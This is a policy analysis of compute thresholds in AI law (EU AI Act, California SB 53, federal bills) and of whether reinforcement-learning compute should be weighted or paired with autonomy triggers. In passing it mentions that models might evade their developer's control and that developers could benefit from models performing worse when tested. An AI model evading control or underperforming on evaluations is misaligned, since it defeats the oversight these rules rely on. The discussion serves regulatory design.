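# Weighting Reinforcement-Learning Compute and Adding Autonomy Triggers to Compute-Based AI Regulation

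## How compute triggers work and how they count reinforcement learning

Compute-based AI regulation places legal duties on an AI model's developer once the computation used to train the model passes a fixed amount, called the compute threshold. The European Union, California and New York have such laws, the Illinois legislature has passed one, and bills in the US Congress would add a federal version. The duties vary but mostly consist of publishing a safety plan, testing the model for dangerous capabilities, securing it against theft and reporting serious incidents.

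President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first working example of this approach. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but by then legislators elsewhere had taken up the idea. Developers used to put nearly all their computing into teaching a model to predict text. They now also use a good deal of it for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This practice is much of what enables a model to complete long tasks with little supervision. People now disagree about whether a plain count of operations still identifies the right models.

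### Counting operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind a computer does with decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the number of FLOPs to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed corresponds to the number of operations a chip can do per second. The two are easy to confuse, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, spells out FLOPs as operations per second. The laws at issue regulate the total work that went into one model, however fast the developer did it, whereas a limit on operations per second would regulate the size of data centers.

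A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, over trillions of tokens. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely.

Everything after that is post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a grader scores each attempt, called a rollout. The grader can be a set of automatic tests for code, a known answer for mathematics, or, for conversation, a second model called the reward model, which has learned to predict what people prefer.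 The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the behaviour that scored well more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

For pre-training the arithmetic is simple. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. That gives the rule of thumb

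C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer it to developers as one accepted method and work through several cases. One is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 would take some 130 times as much.

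The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those P is the number used. The formula fits reinforcement learning less well, because generating a rollout needs only forward passes and the developer may discard many of the rollouts.

A developer can instead calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they actually reached. For a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their peak speed, the Commission gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It accepts any method if the developer believes the result is within 30% of the true figure.

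### Two proxies in a row

A compute threshold counts operations, which are harmless in themselves. It uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, so an error in either proxy carries over to the legal result.

The evidence for the first link comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. The error falls fairly smoothly as compute, parameters and data increase together. But regulators care about whether a model can write a working exploit or plan a synthesis, and the relationship between compute and performance on concrete tasks is rougher. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps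 to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. The article responds that all-or-nothing outcomes are often what matter, such as whether a sum is right or a car crashes. That seems correct for regulation, but it makes a compute figure a poor guide to exactly when a given ability will arrive.

The first link also weakens over time. The article cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could get from about 6 × 10^24 operations what had earlier taken 10^26. Post-training also weakens the link for a single model, because fine-tuning and similar methods add capability with far less compute than pre-training needs. The objection about reinforcement learning is a special case of this, and it is stronger now that the added capability includes acting alone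 for long stretches.

The second link, between capability and harm, depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and which tools it is connected to. Narrow models can also be dangerous. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill, in 2024, one reason he gave was that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

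Defenders of thresholds mostly concede all this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* treats a threshold as a filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look, with later evaluations used to judge whether they are dangerous. The Commission likewise calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but keeps it as the most suitable approach for now. On that view, it is acceptable for a fair number of harmless models to exceed the threshold, but missing a dangerous model is a worse error because nobody would have to examine it.

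### What the enacted laws count

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold for serious duties. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, once the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. (A much lower figure, 10^23, helps to decide whether something is a general-purpose model in the first place, and brings lighter duties of documentation and copyright policy.)

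A provider whose model is above the compute threshold may try to rebut the presumption, but it must show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities and cannot rely on its safety measures to do so. The Commission may also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

Reinforcement learning counts toward the Act's compute total, although neither Recital 111 nor the European Commission's general rule mentions it. The recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers computation used in activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The Commission reads this open list broadly. It says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly contributes to updating its parameters, as reinforcement learning does.

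The Commission lets providers leave out compute for training auxiliary models, such as reward models. They can also leave out compute for model evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and exploratory experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something. In distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, they can leave out the compute used to train a stronger parent model. Compute for generating private synthetic data does count, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

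Training compute continues to count after a model goes on sale. The Commission interprets a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, and treats anything the same provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. A provider that starts below the 10^25 threshold must keep tracking the total and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it. A later round of reinforcement learning can therefore push an existing model over the threshold. Companies that modify someone else's model face a separate limit of one third of the original model's compute.

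California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, explicitly counts reinforcement learning toward its compute threshold. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning," or other material modifications. The Act applies to a developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute.

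*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, puts California, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 at the same limit of 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed RAISE in December 2025, while the Illinois bill still awaited its governor's signature. According to CSIS, New York adopted California's criterion late, and legislators then dropped a second tier for distilled models, with a lower cost limit, that had been in an earlier version of RAISE. These accounts do not establish that New York and Illinois also copied California's sentence about reinforcement learning. Without that sentence, a limit of 10^26 would leave more room for argument about post-training.

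The operation count alone decides which developers the state laws cover. A smaller company that trains a model past 10^26 operations is still a frontier developer with some duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the revenue test applies only to "large frontier developers", who have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. CSIS treats these two tiers as one when it describes California's rule as covering only models from developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

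The tenfold gap between the EU and state thresholds makes a large practical difference. According to CSIS, in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models, listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The list is short partly because outside estimates depend on what companies disclose. Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed the White House in April 2026, is not among the three. Its absence is at least as likely to be due to a missing estimate as to a training run below 10^26 FLOP.

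Legal and scientific methods of counting compute also differ. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. A model's compute can therefore be below a legal threshold in a research database but above it in the developer's own records.

### The bills in Congress

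On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced a bipartisan federal bill, H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), closely follows California's law. The operations that count towards its limit include those used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" by the developer. The text prints the limit as "10✖26", which equals 260, but a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gives the intended figure of 10^26 operations.

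The same sentence has a less obvious drafting problem. Elsewhere the bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Those changes need not involve training, so the catch-all at the end of the counting rule may cover very little. Compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning still counts because the bill lists them by name, but compute for a new training method that fits neither label might not.

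The bill sorts developers above the compute threshold by revenue and AI development spending. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months, and must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, also faces assessment by a licensed outside body. Fine-tuning counts towards the spending totals, but a company that never reaches 10^26 operations is outside all the tiers, whatever it spends.

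The bill addresses autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention", or evading the control of its developer or user. CSIS finds that every US state bill it compared also addresses crimes and cyberattacks under minimal human control. These laws therefore already treat a model's ability to act alone as part of the danger, but they don't use it to decide which models to cover.

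Congress has since moved on to other proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were under discussion as of 4 December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before an advanced model is released. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government set bounds on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so SAFE could limit compute directly as well as regulate what developers do with the resulting model.

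Less information is available about coverage. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues includes no compute limit or counting rule for any of the three. The announcement of the SAFE outline, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not include one either, and in it Beyer was still asking for comments on forthcoming legislative text. It remains unclear whether the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the July counting sentence and whether the other two define their models by compute at all.

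### Same rate for every operation

It is wrong, then, to object that compute rules ignore reinforcement learning. California's statute lists it, the July bill lists it, and the Commission's reading of the AI Act takes it in. But all of them add it up at the same rate as pre-training. In symbols, a model is covered when

C(pre-training) + C(fine-tuning) + C(reinforcement learning) > L

where L is the legal limit. The left side is the unweighted total. (The Commission does instruct providers to count all operations "equally", but that is about numerical precision: an operation on short, rough numbers counts as much as one on long, exact numbers. It sets no separate rate for any training stage.)

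Suppose a developer trains a dense model of 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It then uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning to turn the model from a chatbot into a competent software agent. The total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Pre-training on another 830 billion tokens of web text would have added the same amount of compute but probably changed the model much less.

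Three changes would alter that result. Legislators could multiply reinforcement-learning operations by a factor w, the RL weight, before adding them to the total. With w = 10, the model in the example would reach 1.4 × 10^25 and come under the law. They could also set a separate post-training threshold, which would apply to post-training compute whatever the total is. Or they could add an autonomy trigger, under which duties begin when a model's measured ability to work alone passes a set level, such as completing half of the tasks that take a skilled person a full day.

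Four tests help in choosing among these rules and the plain count, but they conflict, so a rule is unlikely to do well on all four. The most basic is risk tracking, which is whether the threshold separates models that could do the harm in question from models that couldn't. A rule can fail this test by missing a dangerous model or by burdening a harmless one, and a change that catches more dangerous models may also burden more harmless ones.

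Verifiability means that someone other than the developer can check the figure. At least in principle, an outsider can compare a developer's compute claim with its chips, running times and power bills, although the EU currently lets each provider choose its own estimation method. Measurements of ability depend more on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance.

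A rule is predictable if a developer can tell, before committing the money, whether it will apply. The EU's system relies heavily on this predictability. Providers must estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins, which they can do because they have to reserve the chips in advance. A developer cannot test a model's autonomy before the model exists, but can try to forecast the result.

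A trigger resists gaming if developers can't easily keep a model's capability while avoiding the duties attached to it. The existing exclusions already make such avoidance possible, because a company can train a strong parent model, never release it, and distil it into a product whose compute count excludes the parent's. Counting reinforcement learning at a higher rate would give developers a reason to relabel it, and an autonomy test would benefit developers whose models perform worse when tested than they otherwise would.

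## The case for leaving the compute count as it is

Two groups oppose refining the count. One thinks a plain total is good enough because it only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. The other thinks the law should cover large AI companies themselves, which would make the exact number of operations used to train any one model secondary.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the filter argument most fully. They concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk but argue that it can still justify duties that are fairly cheap and that a developer can later drop, while expensive or permanent duties need better evidence. They would require a company that crosses the threshold to notify the regulator and study what its model can do. The results would then determine which safeguards the company must adopt. Some precautions,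 such as tight security around the model's weights, can start earlier, as long as the company may relax them if the model turns out to be harmless.

Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration, and does the fuller study only if it has. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform that large is worth checking even if it turns out not to be dangerous.

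Compute suits a filter that has to be applied early and with little effort. Developers can estimate it before training, as the EU already requires. The company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing took place without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that uses less compute to evade the filter also gets a weaker model, if its training methods stay the same.

Capability tests do worse on each of these points. Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of test results unreliable when made before training. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a score considerably. A test can miss an ability that the model has, and a developer can pick tests that its model will fail. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve as an initial filter for deciding which models to test.

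They also consider "effective compute", which scales up the raw count to account for better algorithms, and advise regulators against using it. This is the closest thing in their paper to a reinforcement-learning weight, because both convert operations into a measure of what the operations achieve. Someone has to choose that measure, and outsiders may need to see proprietary methods to check an effective-compute figure. A weight written into a statute would remove the need to see those methods, but legislators would still have to decide how much a reinforcement-learning operation should count, and in what units.

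California law already supports this kind of reasoning. By 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the criteria it must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A plain total would meet these criteria better than a capability test. But the department must also make sure that the definitions reflect technological developments, and critics of the plain total can use that requirement to argue for changing it.

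### Where reinforcement learning fits in the filter

Heim and Koessler advise counting pre-training compute alone, so they don't defend the count that California and the EU use. They point out that scaling laws describe performance as a function of pre-training compute, and that developers fine-tune a model so often that measuring compute again each time would be a great burden. They also thought leaving out fine-tuning would change the total little, because it usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model.

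They knew that post-training could matter far more than its share of compute suggested, citing estimates that it can improve a model as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would. They therefore proposed basing the threshold on finished, post-trained products, and perhaps leaving a tenfold margin for future improvements.

The claim that post-training is too small to matter was reasonable in January 2025 but has since become harder to defend. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on the new kind of reinforcement learning was "small for all players" (quoted in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*). By July, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported that industry estimates put post-training at 10 to 20% of a model's total training budget and that many observers expected the share to rise.

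That growth supports a different defence of the plain total, which Heim and Koessler did not make. Where the law counts reinforcement learning, heavier use of it raises the total without any special weight. Take a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. If post-training is 1% of its total training compute, the total is 9.1 × 10^24, just under the EU's limit. If post-training is 20%, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the limit.

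Some developers already count this way. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on the Thomson 1 language models, follows the EU's hardware method. For each reinforcement-learning stage, the developers included in the count 32 additional Nvidia B200 chips that only ran a language model to score the answers.

This defence works only if reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute. A developer that needs little of it to train a capable agent adds little to the plain total. Defenders can reply that such a developer has usually already used a lot of compute on pre-training. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) limits its blueprint for federal regulation to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers", where it believes the most salient risks are concentrated. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies.

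If they are right, weighting reinforcement-learning compute would change few results. The weight matters only when a model's plain total is under the limit and its weighted total is over. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, the weight is 10 and a model used 5 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the weight matters only if pre-training used between 5 × 10^24 and 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP is over the limit at any weight.

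Caputo (2025) is less confident that the companies spending the most will stay so easy to find. When progress came from larger and larger pre-training runs, regulators could watch who was gathering chips, roughly predict what a run would produce, and limit the regulatory burden to companies that could afford it. Caputo sees growing evidence that this period is ending, with serious consequences for rules that assume it will last. Heim and Koessler had expected any such change to be gradual.

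OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Yet according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it almost certainly used too little compute to come under SB 1047, the California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A filter based on compute would have missed it, but any reasonable list of large AI developers would have included OpenAI.

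### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan take that second route. Their paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes that frontier AI law should apply to a company because of its size or spending. (Ball went on to work in the White House and later announced a move to OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. OpenAI is the kind of company the proposal would regulate.)

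Their sample statute first defines "covered artificial intelligence research and development" as work intended to develop or train advanced models on large, diverse datasets. The express or foreseeable aim must be a model that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning comparable to or better than typical human cognition. The statute then defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such work in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute test.

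Compute thresholds are already, in part, an indirect way to identify rich companies. Heim and Koessler list this among the advantages of compute, and in 2024 they estimated the chip cost of a 10^25-operation training run at $7 million and of a 10^26-operation run at $70 million. But they also cite a finding that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed compute threshold covers smaller companies over time. A spending threshold needs adjusting only for inflation and changes in the industry.

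A company test also makes many arguments about what to count less important. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several, including whether to count computing used to generate synthetic training data, whether to count the repeated part of a run twice if it crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and how to treat an experimental technique that added nothing or a model that keeps learning after release. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out repeated computation and discarded branches of training would let developers omit substantial parts of their work.

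None of this would change which companies a $1 billion spending test would cover, except for a company very close to the threshold. A developer that moves $100 million of chip time from pre-training to reinforcement learning has still spent the same amount, so the test doesn't need to weight reinforcement learning differently.

Their criticism that a training-compute threshold will be insensitive to new reinforcement-learning methods is too broad, because they define training compute as what a developer uses before reinforcement learning begins. It applies to the count that Heim and Koessler recommend but much less to California's, which explicitly includes reinforcement learning. Their point about inference, the computing a model uses while answering, is stronger. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when they have longer to think, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing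 compute regime attaches a duty to inference. A spending test covers the developer whether its models get their ability from pre-training, reinforcement learning or longer thinking.

Developers could also game a spending limit by splitting their research among several subsidiaries, each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat commonly controlled firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball adds that research spending is tax-deductible, so large companies already track it and are more tempted to overstate it than to hide it. This helps more with total research spending than with the part that counts as "covered", because a company that also builds advertising systems or self-driving cars would still have to separate that work from its general-purpose models, and could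 dispute how to divide them.

### Anthropic's combined test

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI that uses both kinds of test. A developer is covered when

C > 10^25 FLOP and (revenue > $500 million or research spending > $1 billion)

where C is the compute needed to train its models, revenue means annual revenue from AI, and research spending means annual spending on AI research and development.

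The company half of this test probably determines coverage in most cases. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can easily afford a training run that cost about $7 million in 2024. The compute half mainly excludes companies that earn a lot from AI without training large models, such as those that build products on other developers' models. A reinforcement-learning weight would therefore seldom change which companies the framework covers.

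In California, small developers that meet only the compute test must still publish a high-level transparency report and report critical incidents (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The committee wrote in an earlier analysis that the revenue test for heavier duties, then set at $100 million, was meant to avoid overburdening small startups. By contrast, Anthropic's rule would impose no duties on a small company, even one that trained an enormous model.

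Anthropic's framework leaves its scope open to revision. It notes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, in which case "it may make sense to introduce a threshold based on capabilities". It also asks a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

### Small developers with efficient models

Suppose a company of forty people takes an open-weight model and spends a few million dollars on reinforcement learning to make it very good at breaking into computer networks. The company falls far below both thresholds in Anthropic's test, $1 billion in spending and 10^25 FLOP of its own compute. California's law probably doesn't cover it either, even if the original model took more than 10^26 operations, because the law defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model.

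A policy report commissioned by California Governor Newsom raised a related worry about company tests. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report warned that thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as its headcount, "may inadvertently ignore key players". It suggested that training compute might be the most attractive option. The Institute for Law & AI had agreed in its comments on the draft that compute thresholds were preferable for now, if combined with other measures. But a plain compute count would also miss the forty-person company.

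Heim and Koessler doubted that such a company could get very far. They expected post-training to improve models without letting them skip several generations of scaling, and noted that some post-training methods work better on larger models. They made that forecast in 2024, before o1-mini, and it is weaker now. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no "very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier. If only a few smaller firms could build them, a second company-based rule might cover those firms. If the ability spread widely, they think strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They would instead invest in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Anthropic likewise devotes the second part of its framework to defences against biological and cyber attacks, "wherever the capability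 originates".

*California SB 53* (2025) defers the problem. One of its findings is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need additional legislation.

Whether waiting is reasonable depends on who reaches a dangerous capability first. If small developers follow the large ones by a year or two, the large developers' disclosures give regulators some warning. If a small developer gets there first by a cheap method, regulators get no warning from either an unweighted compute count or a company test. Giving reinforcement learning more weight could bring some of these small developers under a law based on compute alone, but not under Anthropic's rule, because they still wouldn't meet its company test.

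### Finding the dangerous model

A company test also has an obvious gap, because a regulator who knows that a developer spent $1 billion still doesn't know which of its models to worry about. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the danger often lies outside any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method that a company failed to protect. A strong agent with little knowledge of biology might work with a weaker model that has a lot. Dozens or hundreds of small models might do together what none could do alone. They compare the task to supervising a bank, whose products change constantly, rather than approving a drug, which stays the same once on the market.

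They would therefore require covered companies to report regularly on major new capabilities in any model they are training, storing or deploying. This also avoids arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one. Anthropic similarly proposes a risk report at least every six months, covering every model the developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. A small model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning would appear in that report whatever its compute total, provided its developer was large enough to be covered.

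Heim and Koessler rely on the evaluations that follow the compute filter to identify dangerous models, so the argument for leaving the count alone depends on those evaluations being good. The EU requires them for models above its threshold. California requires less. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says that SB 53 sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures and simply requires them to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer above the compute threshold could meet that requirement by accurately describing a weak testing programme. Anthropic proposes going further by requiring covered developers to bring in an independent evaluator, with access to their most capable models, within six months of the law's enactment.

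## The case for weighting reinforcement-learning compute more heavily

A weighted rule would keep the compute threshold and change one term in the sum. The law would cover a model when

C(pre-training) + w × C(reinforcement learning) > L

where w is the RL weight and L is the legal limit. Supervised fine-tuning would presumably stay in the sum at its ordinary rate. Laws that add up every operation equally already have a weight, which is 1.

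A high enough weight on reinforcement-learning compute could bring under regulation a forty-person company that spends a few million dollars turning an open-weight model into a hacking tool. At the 2024 chip costs that Heim and Koessler give, $3 million buys about 4 × 10^24 operations. A weight of 10 would count these as 4 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. Reaching the threshold would take a weight of about 25.

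### Many diagnoses, few proposals

The main argument for weighting comes from a 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and AI Policy Perspectives, a Google DeepMind newsletter. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, so it mattered little how the law counted the rest. Since then, developers have put more compute into stages that add more ability per operation, and a single total doesn't show this difference. The article's example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the writers think OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o 48%. The writers believe spending the same extra compute on pre-training would have barely changed the score.

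An unweighted compute total can also rank a weaker model above a stronger one. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI's May 2026 list of models above 10^26 FLOP included GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

The joint article doesn't propose a weight. It argues that too little is known about how each kind of compute contributes to capability, or how the kinds interact, to build a robust metric. It recommends research into better compute metrics, broader evaluations, and perhaps regulating applications or organisations instead of models. Epoch AI's own estimates still give pre-training and post-training compute equal weight.

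Other critics and defenders of thresholds also propose no specific extra weight for reinforcement-learning compute. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from an AI developer, pointed out before o1 appeared that reinforcement learning from human feedback could improve a model without a matching increase in compute. It called for clearer counting rules and thresholds that change over time. Transformer's article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests that regulators could also consider reinforcement-learning or even inference compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, agree that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but they recommend counting compute broadly, much as the European Commission does, with no extra weight for any stage.

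No enacted law uses an RL weight, and no published proposal appears to put a figure on one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) comes closest. It examines techniques that let a developer reach a given level of capability with less training compute. The paper estimates that distillation and similar ways of reusing a trained model can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. It would lower the threshold tenfold for such models, which has the same effect as multiplying their compute by ten. For models grown from a smaller trained model, it would lower the threshold to a half or a fifth of its original level. It would also convert unusually heavy compute use at answer time into an equivalent amount of training compute.

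On fine-tuning, in which they include reinforcement learning from human feedback, they go the other way. Fine-tuning compute would count only once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They take the figure from a scaling law for pre-training, by which 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest improvement they could tell from noise. This assumes that an operation of fine-tuning is worth the same as an operation of pre-training, which is the assumption a weight is meant to correct. If the estimate of less than 10% for o1 is right, their rule would have left out the training that turned GPT-4o into a reasoning model. (Pistillo and Villalobos do acknowledge in a footnote that some fine-tuning methods have improved models drastically with 0.1 to 1% of the pre-training compute.)

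### Deriving a weight

To set w, regulators need a way to express the effect of reinforcement learning in units of pre-training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, supply one, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. They calculate it in four steps:

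1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would have reached the second score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The method assumes efficient training throughout, so that C and C′ are the least compute that could have produced each score.

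Call pre-training compute P, reinforcement-learning compute R and the gain G. If the weighted count is to equal the pre-training that would have given the same ability, then

P + w × R = G × P

and therefore

w = (G − 1) × P / R

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, and the result is as good as a model pre-trained with five times the compute. G is 5 and P/R is 10, so w is 40 and the weighted count is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

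Now suppose the developer continues until it has used 3 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, as much as on pre-training, and the gain reaches ten. The model is better than before, but w has dropped to 9, because w is an average over all the reinforcement-learning operations and the later ones improved the model less than the early ones. A statute that fixed the weight at 40 would count this second model at 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, about four times its pre-training equivalent. A statute that fixed it at 9 would count the first model at 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the right figure.

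These numbers are invented, but the drop between them is close to a published estimate. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that a developer must increase reinforcement-learning compute a millionfold to get the benefit of a hundredfold increase in pre-training. At that rate, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning roughly doubles G and cuts w by a factor of four or five. Ord calls this an educated guess. It is based mainly on OpenAI's published curves for one mathematics competition, combined with older estimates of the extent to which longer thinking can replace training.

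The joint article estimated in 2025 that reasoning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months. A weight that was right at the start of such a period would have been about four times too high by the end. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to catch up with the largest total training budgets within about a year and then grow only as fast as they did, roughly fourfold a year. The right weight would then fall more slowly, but a law would still need a way to lower it.

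The legislature could avoid this by weighting reinforcement-learning compute in bands, like income tax brackets. In the example, operations up to 10% of the pre-training compute would count 40 times, and operations beyond that about 5.6 times. Both models would then get the right total. But the legislature would need good measurements for every band, and the existing ones are rough.

### What the measurements give

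Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) gives the best estimates for commercial models. It fits a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, then uses the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute would have matched the score of a reasoning model from the same family. Matching o1 on GPQA Diamond would have taken about 9 times GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Across the models and benchmarks tested, the multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

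Turning that into a weight also requires knowing how much reinforcement-learning compute was used, which most developers keep secret. The Epoch AI researchers think the reasoning models used less than 20% more compute than their predecessors. At 20%, a gain of 9 gives a weight of 40. Ord puts the extra compute for the first reasoning models at about 1%, which gives a weight of 800. A developer knows its own figure, but a legislature choosing one weight for all developers would have to work from estimates this far apart.

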